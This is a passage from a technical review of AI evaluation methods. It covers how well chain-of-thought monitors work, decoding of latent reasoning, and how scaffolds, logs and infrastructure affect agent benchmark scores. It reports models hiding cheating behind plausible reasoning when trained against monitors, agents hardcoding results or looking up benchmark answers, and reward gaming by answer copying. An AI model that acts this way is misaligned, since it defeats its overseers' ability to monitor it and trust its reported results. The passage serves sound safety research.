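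Obeying an instruction about capital letters is also very different from concealing a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship between them depended on both the instruction and the monitoring test. A single controllability score is therefore a poor substitute for testing monitors directly.

### Training models to write more informative reasoning

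Training can damage monitorability. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found in March 2025 that rewarding models for reasoning that satisfied a monitor helped at first, but too much of it produced models that still cheated and hid their intent. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that even when only outputs are rewarded, a model trained to produce safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to do less harm. In the two large OpenAI training runs that Guan and colleagues examined, monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, though it dipped noticeably in one.

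Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tried to train in the opposite direction, so that a model's reasoning reveals more about its output. They start from mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output, and Y the property a monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats. They prove that

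0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

where δ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. If the reasoning carries no information about the property beyond what the prompt already gives, δ is zero.

Training on I(Y; Z | X) directly would require a correct label for every property of interest. Anwar and colleagues instead reward I(O; Z | X), the information that the reasoning carries about the whole output, which needs no labels. The two are related by

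I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The last term covers everything about the output that is unrelated to the property. Reasoning that determined only a program's variable names would raise this term without helping anyone detect cheating. A higher total therefore allows better monitoring but doesn't guarantee it.

The total is estimated by having the model answer each prompt 16 times, each time with new reasoning. The estimate for an answer is the natural log of its likelihood after its own reasoning divided by its average likelihood across all 16 pieces of reasoning. Suppose the likelihood is 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other 15. The average is 2.3 / 16 ≈ 0.144, and the estimate is ln(0.8 / 0.144) ≈ 1.7. The reward is a scaled version of this estimate. Boilerplate reasoning that makes every answer equally likely gets a reward of ln 1 = 0.

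The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters in three settings where a model could earn reward by cheating. In the coding setting, a program could earn full reward by handling only the two test cases the model could see. In the mathematics setting, any negative number counted as correct. In the third setting, the model translated theorems into the proof language Lean, and the reward depended only on correct grammar, so a meaningless statement could pass.

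In mathematics and Lean, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the training rewarded only the task. The models wrote plausible reasoning, then gave an answer that exploited the loophole. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made this worse in all three settings. When the training also rewarded informative reasoning, the coding model stopped cheating, the mathematics model never cheated, and the Lean model cheated less but didn't stop.

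Anwar and colleagues also had another model rate coverage, meaning how completely the reasoning contains the steps that lead to the answer, from 0 to 4:

| What the training rewarded | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| The task and satisfying the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| The task, satisfying the monitor and informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

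Legibility ratings stayed above 3.9 out of 4 throughout, so the monitors failed on text that was easy to read. Coverage can also mislead, as in mathematics, where it rose but the monitor's accuracy fell when training rewarded satisfying the monitor.

A model might cheat on the new reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this with a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. When they told it that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The estimated information rose much less, and a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of runs. The reward may also have reduced accuracy. With the standard prompt, the model got 81.6% of the questions right after training with the reward and 91.4% after training on the task alone. A second comparison, with a different prompt,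 showed no gap. The method looks promising, but its main successes come from small models and from loopholes that the researchers built themselves.

### Staged and natural misbehaviour

Most of these experiments stage the behaviour that the monitor has to find, because real misbehaviour is rare and hard to label. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, for example, researchers prompt the model to carry out a harmful task alongside an ordinary one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) instead uses errors in the reasoning behind correct answers as a stand-in for harmful behaviour, and tests whether monitors can spot them.

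Staged tests can make a monitor look better than it is, because a model given an instruction tends to write about it. Duzan and Stickland measured this by giving seven models the same irrelevant detail, once as an instruction to act on it covertly and once as a passing remark. In everyday choices, such as which flight to book, the monitor detected the influence in 62% of the cases where the instruction had changed the model's choice, but in only 16% of those where the remark had. The gap was 41 percentage points on hard multiple-choice questions and 11 in ratings of essays, job applicants and the like. In coding tasks there was almost no gap, and the monitor detected more than 90% of cases either way.

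Detection also depended on the software around the model. When Duzan and Stickland added a standing instruction like one a developer might use to keep a model focused on practical matters, detection of the passing remarks in everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, though the remarks influenced the models almost as often. A company trying to make its assistant less biased could therefore make it harder to monitor.

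Detection improved when the model had to connect several facts before the detail could affect its choice, rising from 12% to 51% for the remarks that Duzan and Stickland could rewrite this way. Most models had to write out the connections once the chain reached six facts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until it reached 15. This fits the theory that models write out what they can't work out in one pass, and it suggests that stronger models will leave more out of their visible reasoning.

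Natural misbehaviour is not always harder to see. The passing remarks caused small biases that a model could absorb without thinking about them, whereas breaking into a company's network takes planning. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AI systems involved in recent real incidents left a lot of evidence in their reasoning and logs. But investigators mostly learn about incidents that leave evidence, so the known cases probably make monitoring look more reliable than it is.

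Staged tests are good for comparisons. If two monitors read the same runs but only one is given the reasoning, the difference in their scores shows what the reasoning adds in those runs. Staged tests also expose weaknesses that developers should fix, such as a monitor's failure to catch sabotage that the model was instructed to commit. However, a high score doesn't show how often the monitor would catch a model that misbehaved for reasons of its own, since the models in these tests mostly had no such reasons and may have recognised that they were being tested. There will also be fewer bad runs to measure as models behave better. OpenAI's suite therefore includes neutral tests, such as the muon problem, which work on models that never misbehave, but OpenAI says it is an open question how well these tests predict real failures.

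## Experiments on unwritten reasoning

When a model reasons in hidden states and writes only its answer, a monitor that reads text can check the answer but not the reasoning. Evaluators can still examine the hidden states, but how much they learn depends on how well they can decode them. In experiments on small models, decoding has worked better than critics of latent reasoning feared, but those experiments cover short problems. Models that write a chain of thought are also becoming able to do more without it.

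### Whether latent steps affect the answer

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut and another continuous-thought design, CODI, which both learn from worked solutions. Coconut's training starts with a model that writes out its steps, then replaces them with latent ones until no written steps are left. CODI trains a text-reasoning model alongside the latent one and pushes the two towards similar hidden states at one key token.

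Dilgren and Wiegreffe built both designs from two small language models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 1B, and gave each six latent steps. They tested them on arithmetic word problems and on two sets of logic puzzles, which list relations such as "every cat is a mammal" and ask which category something belongs to. They also trained some models to answer immediately and others to reason in text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the arithmetic problems and on ProsQA, the puzzle set with more false trails.

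| How the model answers | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 16.8 | 30.1 | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| After written reasoning | 41.6 | 59.4 | 74.2 | 95.2 |
| After latent reasoning (Coconut) | 33.1 | 35.7 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| After latent reasoning (CODI) | 42.2 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 99.0 |

Latent reasoning is attractive mainly because it takes little compute. On arithmetic, the latent models used 9 to 13 tokens per problem, compared with about 30 for written reasoning. They were also more accurate on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues, who designed Coconut, had attributed this advantage to a search that follows several paths at once.

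To check this explanation, Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five steps and forced the model to answer. On the logic puzzles, the answer almost never changed, even with no latent steps. The text-reasoning models needed between 47% and 98% of their written reasoning to settle on an answer. The latent models may still search in some way while processing the question, but they don't need the latent steps to do well.

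Their advantage probably came from training, because the latent models had learned from worked solutions that the models answering at once never saw. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained another set of models that could answer in all three ways after identical training. On the puzzles, Coconut did equally well with and without latent steps, and CODI's two scores differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. An evaluator who decoded the latent steps on these puzzles would be interpreting numbers that made almost no difference to the answer.

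The arithmetic problems required some of the latent steps, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran their decoding tests only on arithmetic. The latent models still used a smaller share of their steps than the text-reasoning models did.

### Decoding the latent steps

A language model normally ends each pass by comparing its last hidden state with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The closest matches become the most likely next tokens. An evaluator can use a method called vocabulary projection to make the same comparison for a latent step and get a ranked list of the tokens that step most resembles.

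In one test problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top-ranked tokens for Coconut's latent steps included the two subtotals, 30 and then 40, followed by the total, 70. The numbers 3 and 10 ranked high just before the 30, and 5 and 8 just before the 40.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program to search the ten top-ranked tokens at each step for a complete worked solution. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, it found the standard solution in 54% of the problems the model answered correctly. This rose to 65% when the program also accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when it could also take numbers from the question.

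The other three models mostly stored results but not the numbers that went into them. The program found solutions for 65% to 71% of their correct answers when it could use numbers from the question, but only 8% to 17% when it couldn't. Few of these matches were due to chance, because solutions taken from other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time. But the latent steps rarely showed which operation the model had used, so a reader who sees 3, 10 and 30 has to infer the multiplication.

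This search needs an answer key, which an evaluator often won't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method doesn't need one. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each latent step, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests each calculation by changing a number in the question. For example, if the 30 at a step came from 10 × 3, changing Carmen's crosswords from three to six should turn it into 60.

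For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this method recovered a full line of reasoning for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Investigators usually start from a wrong answer, so the method works worst when they would most want to use it. But a failure to recover any reasoning could be a sign that an answer is unreliable.

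### Probing and verbalizing

Vocabulary projection is a simple form of verbalizing, or turning internal states into text. More complex methods train a language model to describe another model's activations in sentences. These descriptions can cover ideas that no single token captures, but they can also be fluent and wrong, and the evaluator has no original text to compare them with. One way to test them is to change the question and check whether the description changes to match, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did with numbers.

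A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in the activations. To build a probe for reliance on hints, researchers run the model on many questions, label the runs in which a hint changed the answer, and save the activations. The simplest probe learns a weight for each number in the hidden state h and computes

score = w · h + b,

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A score above some threshold counts as a sign that the model relied on the hint. Probes are cheap to run, but each needs labelled examples and detects only the property it learned to detect. A successful probe also shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may not have used.

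*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tests how well such methods replace reading a model's reasoning. It compares monitors for models that reason in text with monitors for two kinds of latent reasoning model, one trained with weaker supervision of its latent steps and the other with stronger supervision. The monitors had to tell whether a model had relied on a hint, such as a leaked answer or the user's stated belief. On mathematics and question answering, the results depended more on the task and on the monitor's access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written.

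The relevant difference between tasks was whether the correct answer limits the reasoning that can support it. Few calculations lead to Carmen's 70 minutes, so a model that took the answer from a hint might well show steps that don't produce it. When the question is which of four treatments suits a patient, there may be plausible reasons for every option, so an answer taken from a hint could look well supported whether the reasons are in text or in hidden states.

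The result is less reassuring for outsiders than for developers, because probes and verbalizers require access to activations, whereas anyone who receives a chain of thought can read it. A hospital that rents a model usually can't get activations, and neither can a regulator who only has the public website. If latent reasoning replaced written reasoning, a developer might keep much of its ability to monitor a model while its customers lost most of theirs.

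Hint tests may also understate how much evaluators would lose if models reasoned in hidden states instead of in writing. Models often use hints without mentioning them, so their written reasoning already reveals little on this task. Written reasoning helped OpenAI's monitors much more with behaviour that takes planning.

### How ordinary development changes written reasoning

A developer can make reasoning text less useful without adopting a latent design. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the influence of pretraining, network architecture, reinforcement learning, and training data written by other models. It tracks monitorability indirectly, through no-CoT capability and CoT controllability.

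Better pretraining raised no-CoT capability, and so did some changes to the architecture. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The result is called a base model, and developers often measure its quality by its perplexity. For a text of N tokens, this is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If a model gives three tokens in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4, as though it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

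The link probably exists because people often write down conclusions without the steps that led to them. For example, a textbook may give the solution to an equation straight after the equation. To predict that solution well, a model has to do the algebra within its layers, so training it to predict text better also encourages it to reason without writing out the steps.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gathered evidence on the same link from several developers' models. The post reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. It asks all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to their models' no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. A time horizon is the length of task a model can usually complete, measured by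 how long the task takes a person.

Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026) puts this horizon at 25 minutes for an internal OpenAI model, with a range of 15 to 50 minutes. On the post's trend, it would reach an hour in 2027. Barlark's text is an AI-written summary of the post, so it is a weak source for exact figures. According to the summary, outsiders have trouble measuring this horizon because public access doesn't always let them turn a model's reasoning off. The analysis counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, and left out Claude models that reasoned on more than 10% of the questions. A model is therefore easier to evaluate if evaluators can turn its reasoning off.

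A correlation across models doesn't show that lower perplexity causes higher no-CoT capability. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, and extra layers alone let a network do more in one pass. Architecture can also raise no-CoT capability on its own. draganover gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which is reportedly a looped transformer, and Barlark reports that it scored well above the trend for earlier models. So a developer that stopped improving perplexity could still increase no-CoT capability by looping its model's layers.

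*Chain of Thought Monitorability* urged developers in 2025 to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. They can do this when deciding whether to loop a model's layers, for example. It is much harder for pretraining, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity.

The November study also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability, whereas OpenAI had found in March that further training reduced it. Both results can be true if the effect depends on the tasks and rewards. In that case, evaluators can't predict from the training method alone whether controllability will rise or fall, so they have to measure it during each run.

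OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more intelligent, but calls both measures imperfect. Neither measure tests a monitor, and a model that performs well without a written chain of thought may still write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

Training can also reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that uses Anwar and colleagues' reward for informative reasoning. This improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning text had become less useful, one because of training that compressed it, another because of training against a monitor, and the third because of training on artificial documents. In models with undamaged reasoning, the extra training also helped probes predict unsafe answers, so the reward may make a model's internal states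 more informative too. But the reward applies to written reasoning, so it can't be used on a model that reasons entirely in hidden states.

### Could latent reasoning be easier to interpret?

Some researchers argue that latent reasoning could be safer than text. They expect written reasoning to lose its value anyway, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give acceptable answers also changes its written reasoning. Latent steps look very different from output text, so this training might affect them less. A latent step may also hold a thought that would otherwise take a sentence, and one hidden state could be easier to decode than twenty tokens that all influence each other.

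Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results give this some support, since Coconut's latent steps often held recognisable intermediate results. The weak point is the assumption that each state will hold one thought. A model that reasons in writing has to put its intermediate results into ordinary words, whereas a hidden state can carry far more information than a token and may mix many ideas. Nothing in a latent design pushes the model to keep those ideas separate.

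When a model writes out its reasoning, a developer can both read the text and probe the activations inside the layers, where most of the computation already takes place. A latent design would be easier to evaluate only if its internal states were so much easier to decode that this made up for losing the text, and no result described here comes close to showing that.

### From small models to large ones

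The decoding rates probably won't carry over to leading models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that decoding may have succeeded because the models were trained on worked solutions, which taught them to replace steps written by people with latent ones. Methods such as vocabulary projection might fail on a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining, without such examples.

Model size may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared GPT-2 with a Llama model about ten times as large. With Llama, the share of reasoning they could recover and verify changed by at most 8 percentage points for CODI but fell by up to 49 for Coconut. Their Llama version of Coconut solved only 35.7% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 45.3% in earlier published work, so some of the drop may be due to poor training instead of size. The problems were also short, with at most eight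 steps. Liang and Pan (2026), whom they cite, found that latent models stored intermediate results in tasks that chained fewer than three facts.

The methods should carry over to other models better than the measured rates. Cutting the reasoning short shows whether latent steps matter to an answer, and changing a number in the question shows whether a decoded step is real. Evaluators can run both tests on a model of any size if they have access to its internals.

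Evidence from large models comes mainly from those that write out their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that in AISI's pre-release tests of leading models, some of the properties that make agents monitorable weakened faster than the researchers had expected.

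## Experiments on tools and scaffolds

Even a model that reasons entirely in hidden states has to write a tool call in a form that software can run. The call names the tool and its arguments, and the result comes from outside the model, so evaluators can check the call and the result against other records. But tools also make a system harder to test. An agent with 10 tools can make 20 calls in 10²⁰ different sequences, even ignoring differences in the arguments. Its success may also depend on websites, databases and machines that an evaluator can't recreate.

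### What a tool call leaves behind

Suppose an airline's assistant can change bookings. A customer asks it to move a flight from Monday to Tuesday and charge the difference to the card ending in 4411.

| Step | What happens | What a full log holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scaffold assembles the model's input from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation | The exact input |
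| 2 | The model reasons, then writes a call with a booking number, a new flight and a card | The raw output, with any reasoning |
| 3 | The scaffold reads the call, checks permissions, and runs or rejects it | The call as the scaffold read it, the decision and the time |
| 4 | The booking system charges the card and changes the reservation | The booking system's own record, before and after |
| 5 | The scaffold adds the result to the model's input, sometimes in shortened form | The full result and the shortened one |
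| 6 | The model tells the customer that the flight has changed | The message |

If the airline charges a different card, this log narrows down the cause. If the call at step 2 contains the right card number, the fault lies in the scaffold or the booking system. If it contains the wrong number, the input from step 1 shows whether the model ever received the right one.

The message at step 6 is the weakest evidence, because a model can write that it changed a flight when it didn't. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript of a test from its outcome. For a booking agent, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

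A tool call shows what the model did but not why. An assistant that opens a customer's travel history to find a booking makes the same call as one that opens it for no good reason, so evaluators may still need the reasoning text. Someone could also falsify the scaffold's log, which is a reason to keep the record from step 4 where the agent can't edit it.

Step 1 is often the hardest to reconstruct. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that the instructions may come from a combination of the test, the scaffold and the model's provider. They also want the log to include what the grader received, the rule it applied and its decision, since graders make mistakes too.

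### What the logs of test runs revealed

Most tests of agents use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. The grader usually records only whether the agent passed. To find out what this misses, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), using nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then used language models to search 1,634 of the logs for particular behaviours, and checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand.

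Some agents passed without doing the task, by writing plausible results directly into their programs or, in a few cases, by finding the benchmark's answers online. Other agents faced obstacles that had little to do with ability. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent met at least one problem such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though the problem may not have caused the failure. In one benchmark, the instructions were to return a blank if the agent couldn't find an answer, but the scaffold's instructions were to mark this in a separate field. Some models then explained why they were abstaining, and the grader counted the explanation as an answer.

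Very different failures also received the same score. A web agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card details. In the flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes paid with the wrong card.

Kapoor and colleagues also found a mistake in their own set-up when they examined the logs. One scaffold that came with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, contained examples from the test itself. They had already paid for the runs, but discarded the results.

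Kirgis and colleagues later examined the airline part of τ-bench more closely, using 13 models. They scored agents by pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds five times in a row on the same task. This is a demanding measure, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt scores only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. Half of the 50 tasks turned out to be faulty:

- In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow.
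- Eight gave ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer.
- Eight had database or grading errors.

Without those 25 faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the agents had averaged 1.6% on them. Removing them was bound to raise the average because Kirgis and colleagues had started their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, but they also checked each task by hand.

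In the same logs, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to break the airline's policy when a customer pressed for an exception, even though the two models had similar scores.

Such problems are widespread, but nobody knows how often they occur. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited runs from 15 benchmarks and found validity problems in 0% to 67% of the runs, depending on the benchmark. Five of the samples contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so the higher rates don't apply to whole benchmarks.

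Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not make reading logs unnecessary, because no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. A harder problem is that the language models reading the logs also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and they recommend checking the models' labels against human judgements on logs that were not used to write the instructions. The amount of checking needed depends on the claim. One confirmed case is enough to show that an agent can delete a customer's database, but showing that a habit makes agents fail requires reliable counts of that habit in both passes and failures.

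### A score belongs to a model and a scaffold together

On CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives the code behind a published scientific paper and has to reproduce the results. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had used its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, for every model. An outside researcher then tried Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. The leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page gives these results, from one run of 45 tasks for each pair:

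| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% (23 tasks) | 42.2% (19 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% (19 tasks) | 77.8% (35 tasks) |

The older model leads by four tasks with CORE-Agent, but the newer one leads with Claude Code. If model and scaffold contributed separately to the score, switching scaffolds would change both models' scores by about the same amount. Instead, the older model solved four fewer tasks with Claude Code, and the newer one solved 16 more. A four-task lead in a single run could easily be chance, but a gain of 16 is much too large for that. So there is strong evidence that the scaffold changed the gap between the models, but it is uncertain whether their order really reversed.

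The leaderboard's team doesn't know the cause. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It compared Claude Code with ReAct, a very simple loop in which the agent acts, reads the result and acts again. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code did better in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, which is practically a tie. If a plain loop does as well as Claude Code, CORE-Agent may have been holding the model back, although METR used different tasks.

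Studies from 2026 disagree about how much scaffolds matter in general. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. The minimal scaffold didn't trim the model's input or retry failed tool calls. The fullest did both, checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, whereas changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5. In six of nine comparisons, changing the scaffold reversed which of two models scored higher.

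That design makes a large scaffold effect more likely, because Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores and scaffolds that were deliberately different. Three of the six reversals also depend on a lead of half a point, or one run in 200. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on the same benchmark and found that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run they picked.

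In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore compared scaffold changes with reruns. They ran seven models in three scaffolds that programmers already use, and found that changing the scaffold altered about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. The scaffold OpenCode was an exception with two models, trailing by 8 to 9 points with one and leading by 14 with the other. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models ranked in the same order across three scaffold settings, and the scaffold mainly affected how consistent their runs were.

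These findings are fairly compatible, since mature scaffolds tend to give similar results, while one that doesn't give the model something it needs can seriously lower its score. A small average difference between scaffolds can also hide large differences on particular kinds of task. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks with Anthropic's scaffold and with a neutral one. Anthropic's scored 9 points lower on 61 tasks in software projects and 23.7 points higher on 19 contest problems, so the overall averages were close. The size of that lead is very uncertain because there were so few contest problems.

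*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that it is difficult to build a scaffold that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one on a hard benchmark. But buyers and regulators often compare models of similar ability, whose ranking a scaffold is more likely to reverse.

Adding tasks does little to solve this. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how far a ranking of models would hold up under new tasks and scaffolds. In simplified notation, their measure is

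reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t·s)),

where M is the variance between models that persists everywhere, T and S are the parts of the models' advantages that depend on the task and on the scaffold, and E is everything else. The evaluator uses t tasks and s scaffolds. As t grows, the terms containing it shrink towards zero, but S/s stays the same. If S equals M and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + ½) ≈ 0.67 with any number of tasks. Four scaffolds raise the limit to 0.8.

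Across nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of model-scaffold pairs, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. On the benchmark with the least reliable model ranking, even infinitely many tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the individual estimates are rough, but the limit on how much adding tasks can help follows from the formula for reliability.

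### Why a weak scaffold understates capability

A scaffold can stop a capable model from finishing a task by leaving out a tool, returning an unclear error or filling the model's input with old material. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested the effect of old material on a model that could read only 20,480 tokens at a time. One version of the scaffold supplied the conversation in order. The other shortened older tool results as space ran out and intervened when the agent stalled or repeated itself. The model completely solved 43 of 169 software tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. The second version shortened only what the model received and kept the full record, so evaluators lost no evidence.

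Testing a model with only one scaffold, even a good one, may miss some of what the model can do. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading scaffolds that all used GPT-4o on 300 software problems. The best solved 147, but 184 were solved by at least one of the five. Part of that difference is luck, since five attempts with the same scaffold would also solve more problems than one attempt.

An agent that passes a task honestly shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may be the fault of the scaffold, the grader or the machine, so a score is closer to a lower bound on capability than to a measurement of it. When a test result falls well short of what the model can do, this is called under-elicitation. After the scaffold change on CORE-Bench Hard, the leaderboard's team also corrected grading errors and removed a task that depended on a dead link. Together, these changes raised Opus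 4.5's score from 42% to 95% with no change to the model. Few of the grading errors had been noticeable when the best agents scored about 20%.

A weak scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is, which matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer might release a model because it failed to break into a test network, even though a user with a better scaffold could get it to succeed.

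### Machines and time limits

Agents install software, run programs and wait for results, so their scores also depend on the computer they use. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, under six resource settings with the same model, scaffold and tasks. The score was 6 points higher with no cap on resources than under the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it used more than its recommended memory or processing power.

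Increasing resources to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points, so agents were solving tasks they couldn't solve before. In one statistics task, some models first installed many standard packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from models that use resources sparingly to models that use whatever is available.

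Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed allocation of resources and a higher cut-off, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until evaluators document and match their settings. Extra resources affect scores less on lighter work. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

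Time limits cause similar problems. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing both time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2 raised scores by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a handful of tasks that had repeatedly run out of time. Delays from a slow connection to the model or a shared download link count against the same time limit. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), the weakest agents failed more often by running out of time than by giving wrong answers. An evaluator who sees only the score can't tell whether such an agent was incapable, slow or held back by its machine.

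Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method of setting resources and gave every task an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. Its version numbers now also show whether old results need to be updated. If the first number changes, evaluators need to run the agents again. If the second changes, they need to regrade the earlier runs, which is possible only if someone saved the agents' work. If the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

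Evaluators can't control some of the conditions a test depends on. Websites add checks that block automated visitors, and Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping its name. Even a large developer can struggle to rebuild a test. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues.

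### Choosing a scaffold for a test

Evaluators can use one standard scaffold for every model, look for the best scaffold for each, or test the one that people actually use.

A standard scaffold makes it easier to compare models and repeat a test, and it keeps a developer from gaining an advantage by tuning the scaffold to its own model. But any scaffold's instructions and tools will suit some models better than others. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard began with standard scaffolds because its team assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely connected. The team is reconsidering this after the CORE-Bench result. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing at least two models with each of two scaffolds to see whether the models' ranking changes.

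Best-effort testing comes closer to the limit of what a model can do, so it suits tests of dangerous capabilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one such process. METR chooses and adjusts a scaffold on a small set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate set, so that the scaffold isn't tuned to the tasks used for the final result. Reviewers then look for cheating and check whether the agent had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, and the result still depends on the evaluators' skill. Commercial scaffolds can make it harder because, as Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page notes, some adjust how hard the model reasons in ways an evaluator can't see or correct.

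Testing a system in its deployed scaffold is the right way to find out how it behaves with its users. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises the common assumption that a model's answers to questions predict what it will do as an agent. An agent receives different inputs, can take actions and has to respond to their results. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary, but the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who relies on questions alone. The drawback of testing in the deployed scaffold is that the results apply only to that scaffold. An airline, for example, would have to test its assistant again after changing the tools or instructions, and a good result wouldn't show what the same model could do in another company's software.

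A developer can make all three kinds of test possible by offering the model separately from its product and letting evaluators keep the version of each constant. If the model is available only inside a product that changes without notice, outsiders can test only the deployed system and may be unable to repeat their tests.

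## Experiments on retrieval and memory

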